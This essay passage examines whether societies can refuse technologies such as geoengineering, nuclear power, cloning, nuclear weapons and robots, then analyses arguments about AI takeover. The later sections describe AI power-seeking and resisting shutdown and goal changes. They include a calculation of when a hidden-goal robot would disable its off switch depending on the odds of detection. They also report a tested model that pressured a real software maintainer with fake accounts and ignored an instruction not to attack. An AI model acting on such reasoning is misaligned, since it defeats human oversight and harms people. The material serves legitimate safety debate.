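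Much of the resistance to solar geoengineering came from climate scientists. Until 2006 the subject was taboo, and journals published one or two papers on it a year. Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo that year, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments were harder to start. Governments rarely paid for research because most climate scientists opposed the technology, and environmental groups campaigned against individual tests. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that the SCoPEx project, which hoped eventually to release calcium carbonate dust into the stratosphere, called off its plans for Sweden in 2021 after opposition from groups including the Indigenous Saami people. This kind of refusal sustains itself, because governments won't use a technology until it has been shown to be safe, and showing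 that requires experiments.

The estimate of trillions is a guess about something no one has done. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection for the Carnegie Endowment, describes strong evidence that the particles would start to lower the average temperature within months. But climate models disagree about how rainfall would change in some regions, and nobody can predict the effect on monsoons precisely. A government that worries about its harvests may therefore be turning down a risk rather than a sure benefit.

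The world may also just be waiting to spray reflective particles to cool the planet. Warming will do most of its damage later, and cooling would start soon after spraying did, so there has been little reason to hurry. Resistance to the idea is now weakening. Stardust, a company founded in 2023 to develop the particles, has raised $75 million and hopes to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that most scientists had avoided discussing for decades.

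Governments have taken different approaches to solar geoengineering. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on its use. Church (2026), who campaigns for a permanent ban, welcomes the call in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* but considers it too weak.

### Nuclear power in three countries

France and Italy both had nuclear reactors by the 1960s, but then took very different paths. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government announced a huge program of reactor building without a public or parliamentary debate, and nuclear plants now produce about 70% of the country's electricity. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had shut all four of its reactors by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, just after the accident at Fukushima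 in Japan.

The United States never voted to stop building nuclear reactors, but its regulator kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to the nuclear study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). After 1978, companies started only two reactors that they later finished, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

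AI Impacts estimates what this cost. Suppose better rules made nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, and it replaced coal for 20% of US electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. The direct saving would be

$20 × 800 million = $16 billion a year.

The switch would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from coal smoke. These numbers depend heavily on nuclear power replacing coal. If it replaced natural gas instead, it would prevent about 2,000 deaths and save hardly any money directly. Coal's share of US electricity had already fallen to about 20% by 2022, so the larger estimate is based on the new reactors replacing nearly all of it.

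The only total for Italy comes from the pro-nuclear government elected in 2008, which claimed that the decision to give up nuclear power had cost more than €50 billion. Germany's case is better documented. Closing half of its reactors added about $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year. The benefits, less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth about $0.2 billion. Germany still closed the remaining reactors in 2023.

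Refusing to build can also make a technology worse. The cost of many technologies follows a learning curve,

*C*(*x*) = *C*₁ × *x*^(−*b*),

where *x* is the total amount built so far, *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how fast people learn. Each doubling of *x* then cuts the cost by the same fraction. If that fraction is 20%, three doublings cut the cost almost in half. Nuclear plants seem to have followed such a curve until about 1970. After that, companies built fewer of them and learned less, and the high price became another argument against building. Anyone who looks only at today's prices could conclude that nuclear power failed because it was expensive, when people's decisions partly made it expensive.

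Opposition only partly explains delays and cost overruns. The French faced much less effective opposition, yet ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025) reports that their first major project of recent times ran 17 years late and more than €20 billion over budget.

Italy's refusal may be ending after 39 years. On September 23, 2026, the Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that lets the government write rules for new reactors. The law doesn't authorize anyone to build one, according to Zampano (2026), in *Italy’s parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*. In a June poll, 51% of Italians supported restarting nuclear power, but most didn't want a plant near their homes. Italy has meanwhile been buying electricity from French reactors, according to The Straits Times' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni’s plan to restart nuclear power*, which makes its refusal look less complete and less of a sacrifice.

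### Infecting volunteers and cloning people

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that such trials might have made covid vaccines available over a month earlier. That could have prevented many thousands of deaths, and the group estimates the money at stake at billions to trillions of dollars. The group's own list gives bolder estimates of $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives, so these are rough guesses. Nobody ran a challenge trial of a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

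Those who held back from challenge trials were mostly drug companies and the review boards that approve medical research. A US law of 1974 set up the American boards after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI Impacts points to the boards' incentives, since people blame them if a volunteer dies in a trial they approved, but hardly anyone blames them for the patients who die while a vaccine is still in testing. Researchers still ran at least 60 challenge trials, on 25 pathogens, between 1970 and 2018.

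Human cloning is a clearer case of societies refusing a technology. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method. Dozens of countries prohibit cloning to produce a child, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning in 2005. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human.

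Even strong norms don't stop everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, though most scientists in the field considered such editing off limits. A Chinese court sent him to prison. If the danger comes from many people doing something, a norm that only one person breaks has still largely worked.

It is hard to say what people have given up by not cloning humans. Cloning babies would not make any army or company stronger within a year.

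### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

Nuclear weapons are a much more serious test of whether societies can take different paths with the same technology. In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 states had them. More than sixty years later, nine states have them.

The limited spread of nuclear weapons is the best historical example for people who think the future is open. Many rich countries could have built a bomb and didn't. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to build them, and inspectors check these states' civilian nuclear plants. Kennedy's warning may have helped prevent the spread he predicted. He gave it while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and that August the United States,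 the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground.

Nuclear weapons are also a good case for determinists. The Soviet Union built the bomb because the United States had it, China because it feared both, India because it feared China, and Pakistan because it feared India. No international agreement stopped any of these states once its leaders decided they needed the weapon. Many of the states that held back had a substitute. Germany, Japan and South Korea, for example, get much of the protection without building their own weapons because they rely on American ones to deter an attack.

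The two readings are compatible if the question is how many states will have nuclear weapons, not whether any will. Treaties and alliances seem to have greatly changed the number of states that have them, but they came too late to affect whether any state would.

AI Impacts notes that most past dangers grew with the number of machines, so two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one. But if a single advanced AI system could endanger everybody, limiting the number of builders to nine would be a failure.

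### Does any refusal pass the test?

To count against Barnett and colleagues, a case has to meet both of their conditions.

| Technology | Good substitute? | Quick, decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Better guns in Japan | No, in a war | Yes in a war, but there was hardly any |
| Geoengineering | Partly: cutting emissions, sea walls | No, because every country shares the cooling |
| Nuclear power | Yes: coal, gas, imported electricity | No |
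| Challenge trials | Yes: ordinary vaccine trials | A month or two, with little extra profit |
| Human cloning | Yes, for most purposes | No |
| Nuclear weapons | For states with a nuclear ally | Yes |

Only the last row has refusals that nearly pass. Sweden worked toward a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, when it faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic and had no formal ally, but gave up the effort. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Even these cases are arguable, because Swedish leaders had reason to expect American help in a war, and South Africa's leaders gave up their bombs when foreign threats were fading and their own rule was about to end.

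There is no clear counterexample to the premise, and in that sense Barnett and colleagues are right. But it has had only perhaps two or three real tests, so it is a reasonable guess rather than a law of history. Hardly any technology has been both irreplaceable and quickly decisive, and in most of those cases a rival already had the technology before anyone seriously tried to hold back.

AI Impacts acknowledges that the main weakness of its cases is that it is unclear who could have captured the gains. A $1 trillion benefit to the world does not give any single country or company a $1 trillion incentive. A country that cools the planet pays the full cost and gets only its share of the benefit. In the geoengineering study, a large country's net gain is about $10 billion a year, while a threatened coastal city would do as well or better by building levees. Much of the gain from nuclear power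 is cleaner air, but electricity companies cannot charge people for the lung disease it prevents. Pfizer and Moderna would probably have sold about as many vaccines if they had released them two months earlier or later.

A company that built a machine able to do any office job could charge for every hour it worked. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which makes the past refusals a weaker guide. The geoengineering study concludes that human-level AI could be feasible and still not be built. This is possible, but the cases give little reason to think it is likely.

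They do support two smaller claims. People can delay a valuable technology for decades without a world government, using little more than professional disapproval and a licensing office's rules. Small groups can also start such a delay, as local protesters did in the early 1960s when they stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in California. But disapproval works badly against people who can hide what they are doing. The Soviet Union joined a treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s and secretly went on developing them on a huge scale.

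### The same robots in America and Germany

Countries can also buy the same machines and get different results. Factory robots, the programmable arms that weld cars and move parts, are the best case to examine because economists have studied them in several countries with similar methods.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Nobody had good records of where each robot was, so they calculated how exposed each area was from the industries it had at the start:

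exposure = sum over industries of (share of local workers in the industry × new robots per thousand workers in that industry).

If 20% of an area's workers make cars, carmakers add 10 robots per thousand workers, and other industries add none, the area's exposure is 2. American companies might buy robots because of something else affecting their workers. The economists therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe, which local events in Ohio or Michigan could hardly have caused.

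"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans with a job by 0.2 percentage points and lowered wages by 0.42%. Losses were roughly twice as large in the areas exposed to robots, because some of the gains from cheaper goods went to people elsewhere. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers over the period studied, so the total loss was around 400,000 jobs, a small share of a workforce of well over 100 million.

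*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of measure for 402 German areas from 1994 to 2014, along with the work histories of individual employees. Germany had several times as many robots per worker as the United States, but its total number of jobs didn't fall. Manufacturing lost about two jobs for each robot, or 275,000 in all, according to an earlier version of the study, but new jobs in services made up for them.

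Existing factory workers became *more* likely to stay with their employer, often in a different job at the same plant. Young people lost out instead, because factories hired fewer of them. Some responded by going to university instead of starting an apprenticeship. Robots raised productivity in Germany, but the earlier version found that they didn't raise average wages, so a smaller share of income went to workers.

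| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 |
| Areas compared | 722 | 402 |
| Effect on total employment | Down 0.2 percentage points per extra robot per thousand workers | No overall loss |
| Effect on wages | Down 0.42% per extra robot per thousand workers | No overall gain, despite higher productivity |

The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to German institutions, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Germany also makes many of the robots it uses and exports a great many cars, and the German data include years of strong job growth after 2005.

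*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2024) offers a closer comparison, between German factories that brought in robots with and without a works council. Employees elect the council, which has a legal right to a say in decisions such as dismissals and retraining. Workers whose tasks a robot could do were less likely to leave or lose their jobs in factories with a council, and those factories also trained their workers more. Councils made less difference when workers were scarce, because employers then wanted to keep people anyway.

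### Robots where there are too few people

A shortage of workers also helps explain why some countries use more robots than others. For 2023, the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted 1,012 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in South Korea, 429 in Germany, 419 in Japan and 295 in the United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Demographics and Automation* (2022), estimated that aging accounts for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. Factories rely on middle-aged workers for much of their manual work, so machines are worth more where those workers are becoming scarce. Some of the difference between countries therefore comes from the age of their populations rather than from choice. A country's mix of industries also matters, since carmakers use far more robots than clothing factories do.

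Japanese nursing homes face the same pressure as factories. Their robots are modest machines that help staff lift residents or alert them when someone gets out of bed. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) compared homes in places with more and less generous robot subsidies, to separate the effect of the robots from existing differences between homes that buy them and homes that don't. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay fell, possibly because they worked fewer burdensome shifts.

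The same economists followed homes over time in *Robots and labor in nursing homes* (2025). Adopting robots was again associated with more staff and better retention, and also with less use of physical restraints and fewer pressure sores. This design gives weaker evidence that robots caused these changes, because a home that is already growing or improving may buy robots for that reason. But the study shows that the numbers of robots and human workers can rise together.

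Software can do a different set of jobs from robots, and the first large studies of chatbots disagree about their effects on work. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. It found no effect on average pay or hours, and ruled out changes of more than about 1%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used the records of a large American payroll company and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

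Danish institutions may be part of the reason, but the studies also measured different things. An average over all ages can hide losses among beginners, who also bore the losses in German factories. Both studies describe a period before AI agents could finish a day's work on their own, so they are evidence about a much weaker technology than employers can buy at the end of 2026.

### When the machine can do the next job too

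Evidence on robots shows that the same technology can affect workers quite differently in different countries. How far this holds for advanced robots depends on why the effects differed.

In Germany, total employment held up because service jobs grew as factory jobs shrank. Robots that could weld car doors couldn't look after children or sell insurance, so people could still work in services. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, automation pushes people out of some tasks, but it also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do, and new tasks appear. Employment rises if the effects that help workers are larger than the displacement, and falls if they are smaller. Those helpful effects all depend on there being tasks that people can do more cheaply than machines.

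Suppose robots replace 20 of a town's 100 factory workers, and the money people save on cheaper goods pays for 20 new jobs in cafés and clinics. If a machine could do those jobs for $5 an hour, the cafés and clinics would have little reason to pay a person $15. The extra spending would still create work, but machines would do most of it. A works council could slow the change at one factory, but it couldn't find its members jobs elsewhere if those jobs no longer existed.

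The nursing homes were short of staff, and their robots did a small part of a caregiver's job. A robot that did the whole job would also help with the shortage, but the homes could keep replacing people after the shortage ended.

Refusing advanced robots would also cost a country more than giving up nuclear power cost Italy. Even by its pro-nuclear government's estimate, Italy lost well under 1% of its income a year, and French reactors didn't make any neighbor powerful enough to threaten it. With advanced robots, the difference could grow every year. If two economies started at the same size, and one grew by 10% a year with robots while the other grew by 2% without them, the first would be about 4.5 times as large as the second after twenty years. Those growth rates are invented, and nobody knows whether advanced robots would bring anything like them. But a country probably couldn't fall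 behind that quickly for as long as it could bear a loss like Italy's, which it could bear indefinitely.

Some differences between countries could survive even if machines could do every job. Some countries could reserve certain jobs, such as a judge's, for people. Of two countries with equally few human workers, one could share the income from the machines among all its citizens while the other left it to a few owners. German and American institutions mostly affected who kept a job. With advanced robots, institutions might have more influence over who owns the machines and who may give them orders, but we can't learn from studies of industrial robots how well they would do that.

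## If machines become more capable than people, must they take over?

Institutions can decide who gives orders to machines only as long as the machines obey. Kevin Warwick told readers of a British university newspaper that this would not last. His argument, in Times Higher Education's *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), has three steps:

1. People dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, not because they are stronger or faster.
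2. Machines will become much more intelligent than people.
3. So machines will dominate people.

Warwick told his readers to be ready for "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets.

The conclusion that more capable machines must take over follows only if the most intelligent party always wins, and Warwick's own article contains a counterexample. He imagines the birth of a superhuman with 1,000 times the normal brain power, and thinks people could drop this person into the Thames one night and sleep soundly. One brilliant person has no army and few allies, so machines would need some advantage besides intelligence. Warwick finds it in people's dependence on them. A country whose weapons fire automatically can't safely switch them off in a war, and he thought the internet was already too big and too useful to turn off. This argument is better than the one about intelligence,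 but it shows only that people would hesitate to switch machines off, and they might hesitate even if no machine ever rebelled.

Hans Moravec made similar technical predictions and welcomed their consequences. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he estimated how much computing power a humanlike robot would need. He calculated that a computer would need to perform 1 billion instructions per second to do the retina's work. Because the brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's circuits, he reasoned that matching it would take 75,000 times as much computing power, or roughly 100 trillion instructions per second. Based on the pace of progress in computers, he expected robots with human intellects by 2040. He also expected robots that could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage by 2010, which was much too early.

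Moravec was sure that robots would eventually outperform people at everything. He expected people to live like comfortable retirees while robot scientists, "our artificial progeny", made most of the discoveries. But in his article, people still help write the laws for companies with no human workers or investors. Machines could therefore be better than people at every task without having taken over.

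Hugo de Garis predicted that a war over whether to build "artilects" (short for artificial intellects), machines vastly cleverer than humans, would kill billions of people late in this century. "Cosmists" would want to build them and "Terrans" would want to stop them. This prediction is odd to combine with the view that artilects are inevitable, because the Terrans would have little reason to fight unless they had some chance of winning and preventing artilects from being built.

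### Whitby's reply

In *The possibility of robot domination* (2000), Blay Whitby and a co-author answered all three writers, but conceded that machines could, in principle, come to rule people as tyrants. Perri 6, a British social scientist, had called the idea incoherent. He argued that robots would need real-world knowledge, judgment and the ability to act together, and could get these only by becoming full members of human society. In that case, he thought, they would gain power in ways that people usually consider legitimate. Whitby wasn't convinced that purely rational machines would lack judgment or be unable to cooperate. He seems right, and full membership of a society doesn't guarantee good behavior anyway, since many human tyrants were full members of theirs.

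*The supposed inevitability of robot domination* then makes two objections to Warwick. The most intelligent people don't rule human societies, so intelligence is not the same as power. Even a machine that could dominate people might not want to, and writers who assume it would may be projecting human motives onto it. Whitby also asks why a robot would put in the great effort needed to seize power.

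The objection that power depends on more than intelligence is true of people, but people differ from one another in intelligence far less than they differ from chimpanzees. Charm or inherited wealth can make a person powerful, but neither has given a chimpanzee power in human society. The objection is therefore much stronger against a machine somewhat cleverer than a good professor than against one as far above the professor as the professor is above a chimpanzee.

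Whitby did not want people to be complacent. *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* treats the problem as crime prevention, in which people deny machines the motive, means and opportunity. Engineers could build in failsafes, program systems with ethical rules and have them check one another. Humans should keep the final say over decisions. Whitby also worried that having machines everywhere would make a takeover easier, and he wanted close scrutiny of any government order requiring citizens to use a technology. He suggested, a little mischievously, that the best way to keep technology always with you was to have it implanted, as Warwick had done.

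He saw no reason why people wouldn't take these precautions. This now looks too optimistic, because people aren't really the final arbiters if they approve everything without reading it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that people all over the world paste text from AI systems into their own computers and run it without supervision.

### Where a motive could come from

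Later writers had an answer to Whitby's question about motive. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that machines with very different goals would use some of the same means to reach them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence and made it famous in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Imagine a robot whose only goal is to cure malaria, and which chooses its actions by predicting which ones make a cure most likely.

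1. If someone switches the robot off, it can't do any more research. It therefore has a reason to stay on, although nobody gave it a wish to survive.
2. If someone changes its goal to curing cancer, it will stop working on malaria. So it has a reason to prevent such changes.
3. More money, computers and laboratories would speed up the research, which is a reason to acquire them.
4. People own most of these resources and can switch the robot off. So it has a reason to reduce their power over it, or to hide its plans until it can.

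These steps would be much the same if the robot's goal were instead to win lawsuits or cover the Moon in solar panels.

A toy model shows why the argument covers so many goals. Suppose that switching the robot off leads to one outcome, and leaving it on lets it choose among *n* others. If we rank all the outcomes at random and give the robot that ranking as its preferences, the chance that it would rather stay on is

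*n* / (*n* + 1).

This is 90% with nine other outcomes and 99% with 99 others. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

But nobody chooses a robot's goals at random. If engineers can reliably train it to rank shutting down when people ask above every other outcome, the number of other outcomes doesn't matter. So the model shows what to expect if training fails, not how likely that is. The argument also applies only to machines that plan in the real world. A chess program protects its queen but not its power supply, because it considers only moves on the board.

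Having a reason to do something is also different from having a good enough reason. Suppose the malaria robot has a 90% chance of success if it leaves its off switch alone. If it disables the switch and nobody notices, its chance rises to 99%, but if people notice, they shut it down for good. With a 30% chance of detection, disabling the switch gives

0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 69%,

so the robot leaves the switch alone. If the robot becomes so skilled that the chance of detection is only 1%, the result is 98%, and it disables the switch. Its goal is the same in both cases. A machine of this kind would behave well while it was weak and badly once it was strong, which makes its early good behavior hard to interpret.

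### A prediction with an "if"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed this reasoning into a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its thesis is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses "anything remotely like current techniques" to build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

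In 2022 Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable" in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke. The book is less fatalistic. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares urge people not to build the machine and propose an international halt. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the book's website, they even say that humanity should build superintelligence someday, once people understand far more. They think extinction is very likely on the present course, but not inevitable.

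Their argument has several premises, and critics have attacked most of them.

**Nobody designs an AI system's goals.** Engineers start with billions of random numbers, called weights, and repeatedly make small adjustments to them to improve the system's answers. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares this to growing a plant with soil, water and sunlight while knowing hardly anything about its DNA. Few critics dispute this premise.

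**A superintelligence will have goals of its own.** Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to "want" success, in the sense that a chess program wants to win. In one of their examples, OpenAI's model o1 was tested on retrieving files by breaking into computer systems. One server wasn't running because of a programmer's mistake, so o1 found another way in, started the server and finished the task.

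Yudkowsky and Soares assume that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without long-term goals, but they hardly argue for it. According to The Argument, most intelligent disagreement is about this assumption. Many people imagine a much better ChatGPT, which could help cure cancer by answering questions and have no goals beyond that. Such a system may be possible, but it would protect people only if companies stopped there. They are already selling agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, because a system that only answers questions is less useful.

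**The machines will have the wrong goals.** Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Evolution favored people who found energy-rich food, but it produced people who like sweetness so much that they invented sucralose, which has no nutritional value. Similarly, a company may train a system to be helpful and get one that pursues a goal only loosely connected to helpfulness. The difference may not show until the system has enough power to achieve that goal.

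In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) think evolution is a bad comparison for AI training. They also call full automation inevitable, and their company depends on it, but they reject the idea that it must end in takeover. Evolution can change only genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts every weight in the network directly, which they think makes it more like human learning. A child brought up in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

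This weakens the comparison with evolution. Kraus adds that no engineer was watching evolution, ready to pause it and run tests. But the example of the child is less reassuring than it looks, because children are born with brains that evolved to learn from other people. Nobody knows whether an AI system that learns to say the right things about lending also cares about them.

Barnett and colleagues also object to the evidence in the book's online supplement, which includes cases of AI models blackmailing people, cheating at programming tasks and praising Hitler. They say these behaviors are rare, and human rather than alien. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that a superintelligent *human* would be dangerous too, because people often have selfish goals that others don't share. Human motives aren't necessarily safe, but if AI systems mostly pick up ordinary ones, many of them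 might care about people, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will destroy people without hating them, because it will use the Earth's resources for its own ends. Similarly, people destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land, even though most people wish orangutans well.

Some people wouldn't mind if machines replaced humanity. The book's website quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. It also reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital minds. This is a harsher form of Moravec's view. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they would also welcome a universe full of strange, happy minds, but that a carelessly built superintelligence would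 probably not create one and might not even be conscious. So they disagree with Sutton and Page partly about facts, not just about whether humans are special.

### Would the machine win?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare people fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. They can't predict how the machine would win, just as you can't predict which moves the chess program Stockfish will use to beat you. The Argument agrees on this point, and compares the human side to five-year-olds who plan to lock their parents in a room but don't know enough to see what would give them away.

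Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that this is the weakest part of the book. In chess, both players can see the whole board and start with equal pieces, but a rogue AI would begin with far fewer resources than any government. It would also have to understand biology, wars and elections, where even brilliant people need slow experiments to find out whether they are right. The book's guess is that a superintelligence would crack the secrets of DNA in less than a week. But it also says that some complex systems are unpredictable however clever you are, which is why it doubts that engineers can control the AIs they grow. Understanding AI is right that these two claims are in tension. A machine wouldn't need to predict everything to win, but it might need years of trial and error, and people could notice.

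Understanding AI also observes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped win the Second World War without gaining any political power. This repeats Whitby's objection and has the same weakness. Understanding AI makes a better point about chess, where anyone can draw with a program by running a copy of it. People facing a rogue AI could likewise ask other AI systems for help, so the outcome depends on whether the best machine is much cleverer than people advised by the second best. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people couldn't trust those advisers either, and that the machines might side with one another. The answer therefore depends, like the premise about goals, on whether engineers can give at least some systems the right goals.

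Much of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic. Kraus notes how much help Sable gets from careless humans. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. In reality, government institutes were already testing AI models by 2026, and investigators were publishing reports on the models' misbehavior. People might still be far too careless, but not in the way the story describes. Kraus suggests making it harder for an AI to do what Sable does, through better security at AI companies and biology laboratories and cheap AI systems that monitor the more powerful ones.

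### Only one try?

Engineers might find and fix bad goals in early AI systems, as they did with problems in cars and planes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work. They argue that engineers can test an AI safely only while it is too weak to kill everyone. Once it is strong enough, a mistake is fatal, so methods tested only on weak systems have to work the first time on a strong one. Kraus reports that they compare this to a spacecraft, which can pass every test on Earth and still fail near Mars.

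Barnett and colleagues don't believe in such a sharp line. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them. They note that each generation of language models so far has followed instructions better than the last. Kraus agrees that a sudden jump is far from certain, and thinks people could use today's systems to help make the next ones safe.

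A gradual change would help a lot if problems showed up early, but less with a machine that reasons like the malaria robot, because its most important faults would stay hidden until it was strong enough to act on them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer their critics with a story about young dragons that, once fully grown, look at one another, nod, and roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. They also complain that it's impossible to refute a theory in which a friendly machine may just be pretending. You could suspect that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned, but without evidence you shouldn't. This argument is a good reason not to be nearly certain of disaster, but a weaker reason to feel safe, because people have thousands of years of experience with coworkers and hardly any with machines that could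 outwit them.

### Multiplying the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke an argument of this kind into six steps leading to disaster by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
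| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

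Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the probabilities make a big difference. For example, raising just the two 40% figures to 60% would give almost 12%. The first two steps look much more likely at the end of 2026 than they did in 2021. If both were certain, the other four probabilities would give about 10%.

Yudkowsky had already criticized such calculations, calling the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance of clearing each one, Trump had about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. People who make such lists tend to avoid probabilities close to 100%, so every added step lowers the final estimate. When they estimate the later steps, they also find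 it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have already happened. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is stronger than the forecaster thought and will probably clear the fifth.

The other criticism is that a chain describes only one route. In a 2022 essay, Soares argued that disaster can come about in many ways, and that people need several things to go right to avoid it. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each would give

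1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

But the routes may not be independent. Suppose all three need machines with bad goals, and there is a 12.5% chance that such machines will exist. If they exist, each route has a 40% chance of ending in disaster. Each route still has a 5% chance of disaster overall, but the total chance of disaster is now just under 10%, and adding more such routes could not raise it above 12.5%.

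Critics of Carlsmith's method are right that a long list of conditions can make almost anything look unlikely, and a pessimist can misuse the method to make survival look unlikely too. If survival requires six safeguards to work, and each has a 90% chance of working, people survive only 53% of the time. The method doesn't support near certainty either. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. To get that figure from six steps, each would need an average probability of about 99.9%, and none of the book's premises is nearly that secure. Surveys of experts show how widely their guesses differ, but they don't strengthen the premises.

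### How AI models behaved in 2025 and 2026

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In 2025 Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's for alignment failures and found none that were severe, though every model did something worrying in simulations. In April 2026 Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four leading models safety research to do and reported no confirmed case of sabotage (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

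A more serious case came that July, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the real internet and some safety filters off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into an outsider's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

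The institute's researchers then replayed the worst run in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued to attack in all of these replays, even with all 16 pieces, although it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person when the researchers asked it directly. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

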